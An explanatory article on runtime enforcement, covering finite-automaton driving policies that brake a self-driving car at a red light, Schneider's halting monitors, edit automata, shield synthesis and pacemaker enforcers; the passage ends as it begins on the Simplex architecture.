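# Driving policies written as finite automata that stop a self-driving car when a rule is broken

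## How a driving rule becomes an automaton that can stop the car

A driving policy is a driving rule in a form that a machine can check while the car is moving. One such form is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite set of states that moves between them as it reads events one by one. Engineers can run the automaton as a small program beside the software that drives a self-driving car, and give that program the power to brake when the car is about to break the rule. (Roboticists also use "policy" for the learned behaviour that does the driving. A driving policy in the sense of a checkable rule is a limit on that behaviour.)

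For example, a car may approach a red light at a junction without slowing down because of a fault in its planning software. Many times a second, a small program receives the colour of the light, the distance to the stop line and the speed of the car. The program checks only one rule, and when the car is about to break it, the program discards the driving software's command and applies the brakes. Such a program is called an enforcer because it changes what the car does, whereas a monitor would only report the violation. Checking and correcting a system while it runs is called runtime enforcement.

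### The driving system, and where an enforcer can sit

Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars, has a fairly typical layout. Ishii (2026) describes it in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* as a pipeline of four stages. Perception uses raw sensor data to model which objects are around the car and where the car is. Planning uses that model to compute a trajectory, a list of waypoints that each specify a position, heading and speed for the car. Control turns the trajectory into a steering angle and an acceleration, which is negative for braking. The vehicle carries out these commands and reports its new position and speed back to the earlier stages. By default, one control step lasts 0.03 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 40 centimetres.

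The stages are separate modules that communicate by messages. In Autoware the messages travel over "topics", named channels of the robotics framework ROS 2 to which one program publishes and others subscribe. Apollo, another open-source platform, has a similar design. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) points out that this design lets a new program sit between two existing modules and intercept and alter the messages without changing either module's inner logic. The enforcer's author can therefore treat the planner as a black box.

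An enforcer has three possible positions in such a pipeline.

A rule check can run before planning and change the options available to the planner. Many planners have a higher level that picks a manoeuvre, such as "change lane to the left", and a lower level that computes the exact path. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a system that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and removes the manoeuvres that would break them. In a no-passing zone, it removes lane changes for overtaking before the lower level computes any path.

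An enforcer placed between planning and control receives the planned trajectory and can replace it before the control module acts on it. This position gives the most warning. Sun and colleagues' example trajectory extends eight seconds into the future, so a violation can appear in the plan well before it happens on the road.

The last position for an enforcer is between control and the actuators, the hardware that moves the brakes, throttle and steering. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) puts a selection layer there. The layer normally forwards the driving software's motion command, but when a check of the traffic-light rules fails, it forwards the command of a separate emergency braking system instead. An enforcer in this position can work only on the present command, but the car carries out whatever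 it decides.

This last position also suits end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model maps sensor data to a trajectory or directly to driving commands, and there may be no separate planning message to intercept. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that checks the model's command just before it reaches the vehicle and, if the command is unsafe, substitutes the closest safe one. Each of its rules reduces to a single bound on throttle, brake or steering. The guard still needs the model to expose some information about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light for a rule about red lights. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such models, says that practical versions will probably need a runtime mechanism like this to constrain or monitor the learned planner.

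### A three-state automaton for the red light

A deterministic finite automaton has five parts:

- a finite set of states, Q;
- an input alphabet, Σ, the finite set of symbols the automaton can read;
- a transition function, δ, which gives exactly one next state δ(q, σ) for each state q and symbol σ;
- a start state, q₀;
- a set of accepting states, F, a subset of Q.

The automaton is deterministic because the current state and symbol determine exactly one next state. It starts in q₀, and at each clock tick it reads one symbol and moves to the next state. It accepts a sequence of symbols if it ends in an accepting state.

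The rule to encode comes from Article 23 of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals. In the text published by Riigi Teataja, Estonia's official gazette, a red light means that vehicles "shall not pass the stop line". Two true-or-false variables are enough to check this. The variable r is true when the light is red, and p is true when the front of the car is past the stop line. The four possible combinations of their values form the automaton's alphabet.

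The automaton needs three states. *Approaching*, the start state, means the car is behind the line. *Through* means it has crossed lawfully, and *Violation* means it crossed on red. The first two states are accepting.

| State | Not red, behind line | Not red, past line | Red, behind line | Red, past line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Approaching | Through | Approaching | Violation |
| Through | Approaching | Through | Approaching | Through |
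| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The right-hand column shows why the rule is written as an automaton. A car that is past the line while the light is red may have run the light, or it may have entered on green and still be clearing the junction. The inputs at that instant are identical, so a simple test such as "if red and past the line, brake" would stop the lawful car in the middle of the junction. The automaton distinguishes the two cases because its state records how the car got there. It returns from *Through* to *Approaching* once the car has a new stop line ahead and p is false again.

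Once the automaton enters *Violation*, it cannot leave. Computer scientists call such a state absorbing, a trap, or a sink, and it appears in nearly all work of this kind. The safety automaton in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) has exactly one violating state, which is a trap, and every other state is accepting. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) uses a richer machine for adaptive cruise control, one that combines discrete states with continuous motion. It also has a sink for safety failure, in addition to five control modes. In each case, the state is permanent because no later action can undo a violation, such as crossing on red.

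A monitor can run the automaton and raise an alarm when it enters *Violation*. An enforcer has to check where the next arrow leads before the automaton follows it. For each state and each input from the surroundings, Pinisetty and colleagues define the set of program outputs that do not lead to *Violation*. If the program's output is in that set, the enforcer lets it pass unchanged. Otherwise, the enforcer replaces it with an output from the set.

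For a car, however, p is not an output, because no command can put a moving car behind the line. The enforcer can only brake, and braking takes distance, so it needs an input that becomes true while the car can still stop before the line.

### From measurements to true and false

Speed and distance vary continuously, but the automaton reads symbols from a finite list, so predicates are used to convert the measurements into symbols. A predicate is a statement about the measurements that is true or false at any given moment. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, give the example "the ego vehicle's speed is less than 30 miles per hour", where the ego vehicle is the car under control. At each tick, a small piece of code evaluates every predicate on the latest measurements and passes the resulting row of trues and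 falses to the automaton as one symbol. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ symbols, so the alphabet stays finite however finely the sensors measure.

For the red light, r is the comparison "colour = red" and p is "distance to the stop line ≤ 0". In one example from Sun and colleagues, the plan puts the car 8.15 metres before the line at six seconds, when the light is yellow, and 0.75 metres past it at eight seconds, when the light is red. The symbols are "not red, behind line" and then "red, past line", which take the automaton from *Approaching* to *Violation*. The printed rows are two seconds apart, so they don't show whether the car would cross just before or just after the light turns red. Real planned trajectories contain hundreds of waypoints, so the gaps between them are much shorter.

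The earlier warning that an enforcer needs is also a predicate, "the distance to the line is no greater than the stopping distance", where the stopping distance is how far the car travels between the decision to brake and standstill. This threshold changes with the car's speed. Aniculaesei and Elhajji compute a minimum safe stopping distance from the speed, the system's delay and the braking capability, and compare it with the measured distance to the line. They also compute the greatest distance from which the car can still clear the junction before amber ends. This second threshold matters because the Convention lets a driver pass an amber light if the car is too close to stop safely when the light appears. Their amber rules therefore apply when the light was green at the previous step and is amber at the current one. An automaton can check this because its states record the previous colour.

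Choosing predicates involves more judgement than the arithmetic suggests. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates two jobs, codification and concretization. Codification puts the sentence of law into logical form. A common language for this is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time, such as "always" (G) and "next" (X), to ordinary true-or-false logic. The red-light rule becomes

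G ¬(¬p ∧ X(p ∧ r)),

or in words: it never happens that the car is behind the line at one tick and past it, on red, at the next. For formulas that forbid something in this way, the translation into an automaton can be mechanical. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) uses a construction in which each state records which parts of the formula are true, so that a formula with n parts needs at most 2ⁿ states.

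Concretization then defines p and r in metres and colours, often with more detail than the statute gives. If there is no stop line, the Convention puts the limit at the level of the signal, or at the edge of the intersection when the signal stands in the middle or on the far side. Chinese law permits right turns on red if they hinder nobody. In Sun and colleagues' version, if the light is red and a car that is not turning right is within 2 metres of the stop line or the junction, its speed must be below 0.5 metres per second at some point in the next three seconds. These numbers are not in the regulation; they are adjustable constants that make its vague text checkable. The same system allows the light to be yellow, green, red or black. Black presumably means that the light is off. "Colour = red" is then false, so the three-state automaton would let the car through unless its author adds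 a predicate for dark signals.

### Testing, monitoring, enforcing

Most work on the safety of self-driving cars happens before the car reaches the road. Testers run the software through simulated scenarios, including reconstructions of real accidents, to learn how it behaves in those scenarios. A mathematical proof can cover every behaviour, but only of a model of the software. Monitoring examines an actual run, either as it happens or from a recording. Ishii combines proof with monitoring by proving properties of a simplified controller, then checking whether the real controller stays within the assumptions of the proof. These checks use recorded simulator runs of Autoware and do not control the steering or brakes.

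Enforcement adds intervention to monitoring, though usage of the two terms varies. Aniculaesei and Elhajji call their program a runtime monitor, but together with the layer that switches the car to emergency braking, it is an enforcer.

What an enforcer can achieve by stopping the car depends on the kind of requirement. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and every violation of it can be recognised after finitely many steps. For example, a recording of the drive up to the moment the car runs a red light proves the violation, whatever happens afterwards. The term is broader than everyday "safety". Mehdipour and colleagues note that "stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification in this sense, though changing lanes is often acceptable.

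A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination. No finite recording can show a violation, because the car might still arrive later. Adding a deadline, as in "arrive within ten minutes", makes it a safety property, because a recording can show that the car was still on the road when the time ran out. The three-second limit in the Chinese red-light rule works the same way, and a finite automaton can check it by counting ticks. At 0.03 seconds per tick, three seconds is 100 ticks, so the count adds about a hundred states.

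Braking can keep a car from crossing on red, but it can't ensure that the car reaches its destination. Ordinary software has the same limitation. A theorem from 2000 established that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce safety properties and no others.

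## Monitors that halt a program, 2000 to 2012

That theorem comes from computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider asked which rules a guard can impose on a program if it can only watch the program run and terminate it. The guard sits between the program, which Schneider calls the target, and the machine that executes it. Just before the target takes a step, the guard checks that step against a security policy, a rule that makes some runs of the program unacceptable, and either allows the step or ends the program. Security researchers usually call this kind of guard a monitor, and it is an enforcer whose only response is to end the program.

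A halting monitor can use only the steps a program has taken so far and the one it is about to take. A step can be as small as one memory access or as large as a whole procedure call. Firewalls fit this model, and so do the parts of an operating system that check file permissions. Compilers and theorem provers don't, because they analyse the program's text and can draw conclusions about all of its possible runs.

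### Why halting can enforce only safety properties

Schneider defines a policy broadly, as any condition on the whole set of runs a program might produce. The theorem comes from working out which of these conditions a halting monitor can check.

The monitor observes only one run, so the policy must be one that each run satisfies or breaks by itself. If A(σ) means "run σ is acceptable", the program satisfies the policy exactly when A(σ) is true for every run σ. Rules about information flow don't have this form, because whether a program's output reveals a password depends on what the output would have been in another run with a different password.

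The monitor also has to act without information about later steps. Suppose a run breaks the policy at its fifth step, and a suitable sixth step would repair the violation. The monitor can't allow the fifth step, because the program might end before the sixth and leave the violation unrepaired. It has to halt the program at the fifth step, so the sixth never happens. So if A(τ) is false for a finite run τ, A(τσ) must be false for every continuation σ.

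A monitor also halts a program at a particular moment, so if A(σ) is false, A must already be false for some finite beginning of σ.

It follows that every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. Policies with this feature are called safety properties, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce all of them, and Schneider's example of one it cannot enforce involves a clock.

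When the policy is a finite automaton, its diagram shows whether the condition on continuations holds. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) proves that an enforcer that acts step by step and leaves acceptable runs alone can enforce such a policy exactly when every beginning of an acceptable run is also acceptable. In the diagram, this means no arrow leads from a reachable rejecting state to an accepting one. The proof makes the rejecting states absorbing, like *Violation* in the red-light automaton.

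Schneider drew two practical consequences from the theorem. First, several halting monitors can run side by side and together enforce all of their policies, because stopping a run early never breaks a safety property. Engineers can therefore write one small automaton per rule. Second, a monitor for a strict policy also enforces any looser policy that the strict one implies, but it may halt runs that the looser policy allows. In the extreme case, the strict policy permits no runs at all.

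### An automaton for "no message after a file is read"

One of Schneider's examples concerns mobile code, programs that a computer downloads and runs without reason to trust them. Such a program might read a private file and send the contents to someone else. A simple precaution is to forbid it to send messages after reading a file.

The automaton for this policy has two states, "no file read", where it starts, and "file read".

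| State | FileRead | Send | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | File read | No file read | No file read |
| File read | File read | (no transition) | File read |

Suppose the program's steps are Send, FileRead, Compute, Send. The first Send leaves the automaton's state unchanged, and the message goes out. FileRead moves the automaton to the "file read" state, and Compute leaves it there. That state has no transition for Send, so when the program is about to send again, the monitor terminates it before the message leaves. As with the red light, only the automaton's state distinguishes the two Send steps, which can otherwise be identical.

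Schneider's automaton marks a violation with a missing arrow instead of a separate state. Adding a third, absorbing state and pointing the missing arrow at it gives the same kind of automaton as the one for the red light. A more important difference is that Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states. For instance, a policy that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values needs an ever-growing memory. Schneider didn't expect real policies to need this.

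The policy is meant to prevent a leak, but this is a matter of information flow, which no halting monitor can enforce. The monitor can enforce a stricter safety property, which rules out the leak but also stops messages that have nothing to do with the file. Even then, the symbols must be defined correctly. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and if the predicate for Send misses one, the automaton never reads the symbol that should have stopped the program. Driving policies have the same weakness when a predicate such as "the light is red" does not match actual conditions on the road.

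Schneider and his colleague Úlfar Erlingsson built prototypes for Intel processors and for Java that insert the automaton into the target program's code. Extra variables hold the automaton's current state. Before each relevant step, extra instructions update that state, or halt the program if the automaton has no transition for the step.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Schneider conceded that termination might seem draconian, and considered letting the monitor notify the program so that it could try a different step. Allowing this wouldn't enlarge the class of enforceable policies, and requiring it would shrink the class, so Schneider kept to halting. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) instead treated the monitor as an editor, which receives the stream of actions the program attempts and passes on a possibly different stream to the outside world.

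Ligatti, Bauer and Walker compared four such editors in *Edit Automata* (2003). Like Schneider's monitor, a truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do all three.

One of their examples shows the difference. A program acquires a shared resource, uses it up to twice, and always releases it at the end. The operators find that the system can't handle the load, and decide that each program may use the resource only once and must still release it. A program now attempts the sequence acquire, use, use, release.

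| Automaton | What it does at the second "use" | What the outside world receives |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Halts the program | acquire, use |
| Suppression | Drops the action and continues | acquire, use, release |
| Insertion | Adds "release", then halts the program | acquire, use, release |

An edit automaton could take either of the last two courses. A truncation automaton could halt the program before the second use, but this would leave the resource locked, which also breaks the policy. Halting before "acquire" would avoid this, but would also block programs that would have used the resource once and released it. Ligatti and colleagues require an enforcer to be sound, so that everything it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent, so that it doesn't change the meaning of runs that already obey it. No truncation automaton can be both in this example.

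The reason is that the policy isn't a safety property. A run that has reached "acquire" doesn't yet satisfy the policy, but a later "release" can make it do so. The suppression automaton keeps the program running long enough to perform the "release", and the insertion automaton performs it itself.

This advantage depends on knowing something about the program. The suppression automaton works here because the program always releases the resource in the end. If a program may attempt any actions in any order and stop at any point, and the monitor must pass on each lawful action before it reads the next, then all four automata enforce exactly the safety properties. Suppose the run so far breaks the policy but later actions could repair it. If the monitor lets the latest action through, the program may stop there, leaving the policy broken. If the monitor edits the stream or halts the program,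 it may interfere with a run that would have satisfied the policy.

An edit automaton can avoid this dilemma by withholding actions. In another example from Ligatti and colleagues, a customer program in a market takes apples and must pay for them. The automaton withholds the "take" action until the matching payment follows, then releases both together. If anything else follows, it issues a warning and cancels the purchase, so the program never gets the apples. This way, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs if a computer can decide whether a given run has that property.

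The technique has a limit for programs that may run indefinitely, such as web servers. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that it works for infinite renewal properties, in which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it is acceptable at infinitely many points along the way. These include every safety property and some liveness properties. One example is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The automaton can't force the audit to happen, but it enforces the rule by withholding all other actions until it does.

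The rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens isn't in this class. A program can open resource 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes each resource, but at least one is always open, so an automaton that withheld actions until the run so far was acceptable would withhold the whole run.

Holding actions back also works only if nobody needs their results in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. They note the same problem with actions whose effect depends on when they happen, and a steering command is surely one of these. So the most powerful form of editing, which made every finite property enforceable, transfers least well to physical machines.

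### Actions that a monitor can only observe

Schneider found that a halting monitor can't enforce one safety property, a guarantee of service under which nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The deadline makes this a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, since a halted program takes no more steps.

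Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built a general theory around this difference. They divide actions into those that a monitor can control, because it can prevent them by terminating the system, and those that it can only observe. A clock tick is only observable. They compare two policies:

- After a failed action, there must be no login for three time units.
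- After a request, a delivery must follow within three time units.

Both are safety properties in the ordinary sense. A monitor can't control the failure or the clock, but it can enforce the login policy by blocking the login. It can't enforce the delivery policy. If three ticks follow a request without a delivery, the run is still acceptable, but the fourth tick breaks the policy, and the monitor can't prevent a tick. Halting the program earlier wouldn't help, since the clock would keep running and no delivery would come. Refusing every request would prevent missed deadlines, but it would also block runs in which the delivery would have arrived in time.

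Basin and colleagues therefore strengthen the definition of safety. Every unacceptable run must have a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, and that beginning must end in an action the monitor can control. A halting monitor exists for a policy if and only if the policy meets this definition and two technical conditions: a computer can recognise the beginnings of acceptable runs, and a run in which nothing has happened is acceptable. Schneider had given only a necessary condition.

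The test is simple for a deterministic finite automaton. The automaton fails if the system can lawfully reach a state from which an action that the monitor can observe but not block leads to a violation. The monitor can then detect the violation but can't prevent it. The red-light automaton fails as it stands, because the arrow into *Violation* is labelled with a measurement, which no monitor can block. The test is harder for automata that allow several next states for the same symbol. Basin and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete for these automata, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. If the policy passes, they can construct the enforcer automatically.

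In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2018) refine the division further. A monitor may be able to both add and block an action, only add it, only block it, or only observe it. For example, it can add a delay before the system processes a request but can't remove a delay that has already occurred. It can block an email but can't write one for the program. Schneider's model assumes that the monitor can block every action, and the edit-automata model assumes that it can also add every action.

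These distinctions are still in use. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes BPFence, a system for the Linux kernel that compiles security policies into finite-state monitors in which "violated" is an absorbing state. The BPFence compiler accepts a policy that blocks an operation or kills a process only if the kernel can intercept the offending event beforehand. For events the kernel can only observe, and for missed deadlines, the compiler permits at most an alert.

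### What makes halting acceptable for software

Halting works for a program because the monitor can act before the forbidden step has any effect. For example, a program sends a message through the operating system, which can prevent the message by declining to send it. Schneider's model has no interval in which the program is stopping but still acting. The monitor must also see every relevant step, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. Schneider lists protection from tampering as a separate requirement, met by keeping the automaton's variables out of the program's reach.

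The other assumption is that halting a program does no harm. Bauer and colleagues state that, for the properties that interest them, "it will always be okay not to run the program in question". Ligatti and colleagues later showed that a monitor able to block every action can enforce every safety property that a computer can check, except one. Under that property, every run is a violation, even a run in which the program does nothing.

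Schneider's argument requires that a program be allowed to stop at any point, not just that it be allowed not to start, because every beginning of an acceptable run must itself be acceptable. This can seem odd even for software. Another of Schneider's automata requires that a seller, once paid, do nothing except deliver the service. A seller program that takes the money and then stops running complies with this rule. The stronger rule, that the customer must get the service, isn't a safety property, so the monitor can't enforce it. A halted program is therefore harmless only in the sense that it breaks none of the rules that a halting monitor can enforce.

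Schneider saw no obstacle to using these automata in safety-critical systems, since the requirements on such systems are mostly safety properties. This reasoning is logically sound, but it assumes that the enforcer can halt the system in time and that the halted system is harmless, and neither is guaranteed when a car is moving at speed.

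## Enforcers for machines that keep moving, 2015 to 2019

When an operating system terminates the program that controls a car, the car keeps rolling. The brakes, throttle and steering still need a command at the next control cycle. If none arrives, they hold their last setting or switch to a preset one, depending on the vehicle's design.

A reactive system runs in an endless loop and has to answer every input with an output in the same cycle. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, therefore reject the older kinds of enforcement for reactive systems. An attached component can't halt the system, as Schneider's monitor would, or insert, drop or hold back time steps, as an edit automaton would. It can only replace the current cycle's output, without knowing any later input.

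### How far a car travels before it stops

On a heavy vehicle, even the right output takes time to work. Suppose a car is moving at speed v when the enforcer decides to brake. During a delay t, while the computer sends the command and the brakes respond, the car continues at full speed and covers v·t. It then slows at a constant rate b, which takes v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another (v/b)·(v/2) = v²/(2b). The stopping distance is therefore

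d = v·t + v²/(2b).

With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², this gives:

| Speed | During the delay | While braking | Stopping distance | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 4.2 m | 16.1 m | 20.2 m | 2.6 s |
| 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) | 10.0 m | 92.6 m | 102.6 m | 5.9 s |

The faster car is 2.4 times as fast but needs five times the distance to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Even at 50 km/h, the car keeps moving for almost 90 of Autoware's control steps after the decision to stop.

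If an enforcer waited for the red-light automaton to enter *Violation*, the car would stop about 20 metres past the line, quite possibly in the middle of the junction. The enforcer therefore has to act at least that far before the line, plus a small margin for the distance the car covers between two checks.

The value of b matters just as much. If b is set to 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3 m/s², the car needs 36 metres to stop and ends up 16 metres past the line. Setting b to 3 m/s² everywhere would prevent this, but on a dry road the enforcer would then override a planner that was due to start braking 30 metres before the line, even though that is enough room to stop.

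### A drone that must turn back before the fence

A drone confined to a rectangular area poses the same problem in a simpler form. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno note in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that a drone can be inside the area and already unable to stay there, so they define a smaller set of enforceable states. A state is enforceable if some command will keep the drone in an enforceable state until the next check.

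The drone's enforcer adds two distances, the farthest the drone can fly in one control period and the farthest it can still drift outwards after the enforcer has told it to turn back. When the drone's distance to a side of the fence is no more than this sum, the enforcer takes over and replaces the commanded direction with one that leads away from that side. If the drone can fly half a metre per period and drift another metre and a half, the enforcer acts two metres before the fence. The two distances correspond to v·t and v²/(2b) for the car.

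This also addresses the problem Basin and colleagues identified with events that a monitor can observe but not block. An enforcer cannot stop the drone from crossing the fence once momentum is carrying it there, but it can block the earlier command that would take the drone out of the enforceable states.

The flight software might also produce no command, for example because it is stuck in an infinite loop. De Niza and colleagues therefore add a second enforcer, a short verified routine that runs just before the deadline and sends a default command to hover. Hovering is about as close as a flying drone can come to halting, because cutting the motors would make it fall. If the software's command arrives late, it is based on old sensor data, and the engineers need a rule for deciding whether to use it.

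They tried both enforcers on a small indoor drone that a person flew with a game controller while six cameras tracked its position. The boundary check ran in a general-purpose logic solver, and they could not guarantee an upper limit on its running time. When a check took too long, the hover command kept the drone inside the fence. They give no counts of flights or takeovers, so the test mainly shows that an enforcer can miss its deadline and needs a fallback.

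### Correcting a pacemaker at every tick

A pacemaker is a machine that an enforcer can't simply switch off. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2017), in *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems*, placed an enforcer between the heart and the pacemaker, where it can edit signals in both directions. The heart's signals indicate natural beats of the atrium (upper chamber) and the ventricle (lower chamber), and the pacemaker's signals trigger artificial beats in either.

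One of their rules requires a ventricular beat, natural or artificial, within a fixed time after every atrial beat. They write such rules as discrete timed automata, which are finite automata with integer clocks that count ticks. An arrow can carry a condition such as "clock ≤ 5" and can reset a clock to zero. Each clock only has to count up to the largest number in its rule, so a discrete timed automaton is still a finite automaton, written more compactly.

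At each tick, the enforcer edits the input if necessary, runs the controller on it, then edits the controller's output if necessary. The worked example has one input, A, and one output, B. The two must alternate, starting with A, they must never occur in the same tick, and B must follow A within five ticks.

| Tick | A as received → as passed on | B as produced → as released | Reason for the edit |
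|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | B can't come before the first A |
| 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | B can't coincide with A |
| 3 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | A can't recur before B |
| 4 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | A can't recur before B |
| 5 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | none |

If the controller still hadn't set B to 1 when the time was nearly up, the enforcer would do so itself. In the pacemaker, this triggers the missing ventricular beat. A halting monitor can't enforce such a deadline because it can't produce the required event.

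Pinisetty and colleagues adapt the soundness and transparency that Ligatti and colleagues required to sequences that are still running, and place five conditions on a correct enforcer in all:

- Soundness: some continuation of the released sequence always satisfies the policy.
- Monotonicity: the enforcer can't take back anything it has released.
- Instantaneity: it releases exactly one event for each event it receives, so it can't delay, insert or drop any.
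- Transparency: it forwards an event unchanged whenever the sequence could still satisfy the policy afterwards.
- Causality: it settles the input first, and then picks an output that is lawful given that input.

Instantaneity means that the enforcer can't delay an action the way the edit automaton withheld the apples until the customer paid. A pacemaker, for example, can't hold back a heartbeat to see what happens next.

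Some policies have no such enforcer. For example, an automaton might move from the start state to an accepting state on any first event, then to the trap on any second event. Transparency requires the enforcer to let the first event through, and then no edit can keep the second from leading to the trap. The general condition for an enforcer to exist is that, from every state except the trap, at least one sequence of one or more events leads to an accepting state.

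This condition must also hold when the engineer combines several rules. Two rules that meet it separately may fail it together, for instance if one requires an output that the other forbids, a problem that Schneider's halting monitors don't have.

For a car, the condition is weaker than it looks because it lets the enforcer edit inputs as well as outputs. The red-light automaton meets the condition because whenever the sensors show the car past the line on red, the enforcer can change the reading to "behind line". The automaton then never enters *Violation*, even though the car is in the junction. Editing an input makes sense when the input is a request or may be forged, but not when it is the vehicle's true position. Pinisetty and colleagues mention a cruise controller that receives "brake" and "cruise" together, where the enforcer keeps only the brake signal, and an attacker who feeds false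 data to a drone. Their enforcer does not edit inputs when a policy concerns only outputs, but a rule about red lights concerns both.

Their experiments measured running time by simulating hearts and a pacemaker for 100,000 one-millisecond ticks on an 800 MHz embedded processor. With a detailed heart model, enforcing one rule added between 0.67% and 1.42% to the running time, and enforcing two added 4.61%. With a much simpler heart model, one rule added 6.59% to 10.14% and two added 25.02%, mostly because the model itself took so little time to run. In absolute terms, one rule added less than a microsecond per tick. Counting time in ticks introduces an error of less than one millisecond, and the pacemaker's specification allows five. The enforcer is evidently fast enough to use, an advantage that related authors carried over to cars in 2025 and 2026. The experiments don't measure how many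 dangerous pacing errors it would prevent.

### Shields computed from an automaton

Shield synthesis has assumed from the start that the enforcer cannot control the inputs. Bloem and colleagues developed it for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. An engineer writes a few critical rules as a safety automaton, and an algorithm computes a correcting component, the shield, from the automaton alone, so the shield works with any design.

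The algorithm treats the automaton as a game between the surroundings and the system. In each round the surroundings choose an input, then the system chooses an output, and the system loses if the automaton ever reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can always avoid losing, whatever the surroundings do. The shield intervenes when the design's output would take the automaton out of this region, which may be several steps before it would reach an unsafe state.

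The enforcer cannot win this game on the red-light automaton alone, because that automaton reads only inputs. To make the game winnable, the engineer has to add the brake as an output and describe how the car's position responds to it.

Bloem and colleagues illustrate the method with a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The rules are that the lights must never both be green, that both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and that both must be red for an interval before green switches from one road to the other. A shield that always showed two red lights would satisfy all three rules but stop all traffic, so they also require minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only when it must and as little as possible.

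Minimum interference is difficult because a faulty output can have more than one lawful correction. Suppose the farm road has green and the faulty controller turns both lights green. The shield can keep the farm road green or turn both lights red. These corrections lead to different states, and the faulty output doesn't show which one the controller was supposed to be in. The shield therefore tracks both states and drops one when later outputs rule it out. If the controller next gives the highway green, the shield treats this as lawful, since it would have been lawful after two reds.

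After a violation, a "k-stabilizing" shield may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps. If a second violation occurs during the recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations from the design. For the traffic lights, the algorithm found a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second. But in the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the number of states in the combined automaton, so the method suits a few rules better than a whole traffic code.

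For many systems no limit k exists, because the design could behave in ways that prolong the recovery forever. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017), in a longer paper also called *Shield synthesis*, introduced admissible shields for these cases. Such a shield still guarantees the safety rules, and it picks the corrections that end the recovery soonest if the design cooperates. They also explain why a shield can't enforce liveness, the requirement that a good event eventually happens. A shield that interferes only when necessary would never act, because the event could always still happen later.

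Cars and engines add another complication because their outputs are numbers. In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu, Wang and colleagues give the example of an engine in which one predicate states that the error in the air-fuel ratio is below 0.2 and another that it is below 0.02. An ordinary shield treats these predicates as independent, so it may output false for the first and true for the second, which no number can satisfy. Their algorithm finds such combinations in advance and excludes them from the game. While the system runs, a solver turns the shield's true-or-false output into a number, preferring one close to the recent average to avoid sudden jumps in the signal. The shield took less than a microsecond when the system obeyed the rules and less than half a millisecond when it had to compute a correction.

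In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a car approaches an intersection at 2 m/s while another car crosses. Under the rules, the car must keep a steady speed if the other is at least 4 metres away, and otherwise stop for at least two seconds. They injected a fault that made the car accelerate when it should have been stopping. The shield prevented a collision by stopping the car and letting the other pass.

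The low speed makes this an easy test. At 2 m/s, with the delay and braking assumed above, the vehicle stops in under a metre, well within the 4-metre limit. At 50 km/h it would need 20 metres, so it couldn't stop in time to follow the same rule. The algorithm checks that the numbers in a correction are consistent with one another, but whoever writes the rules must make sure that the vehicle can reach those numbers in time.

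Wu and colleagues also tested a set of cruise control rules, one of which forbids the car to halt unless the car in front halts. A monitor that can only halt the car could not enforce this rule, because halting would break it.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture temporarily replaces the whole controller, whereas a shield corrects individual outputs. Crenshaw (2008) describes the version that the computer scientist Lui Sha published in 2001 as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to gain the features of the first while keeping the safety of the second.

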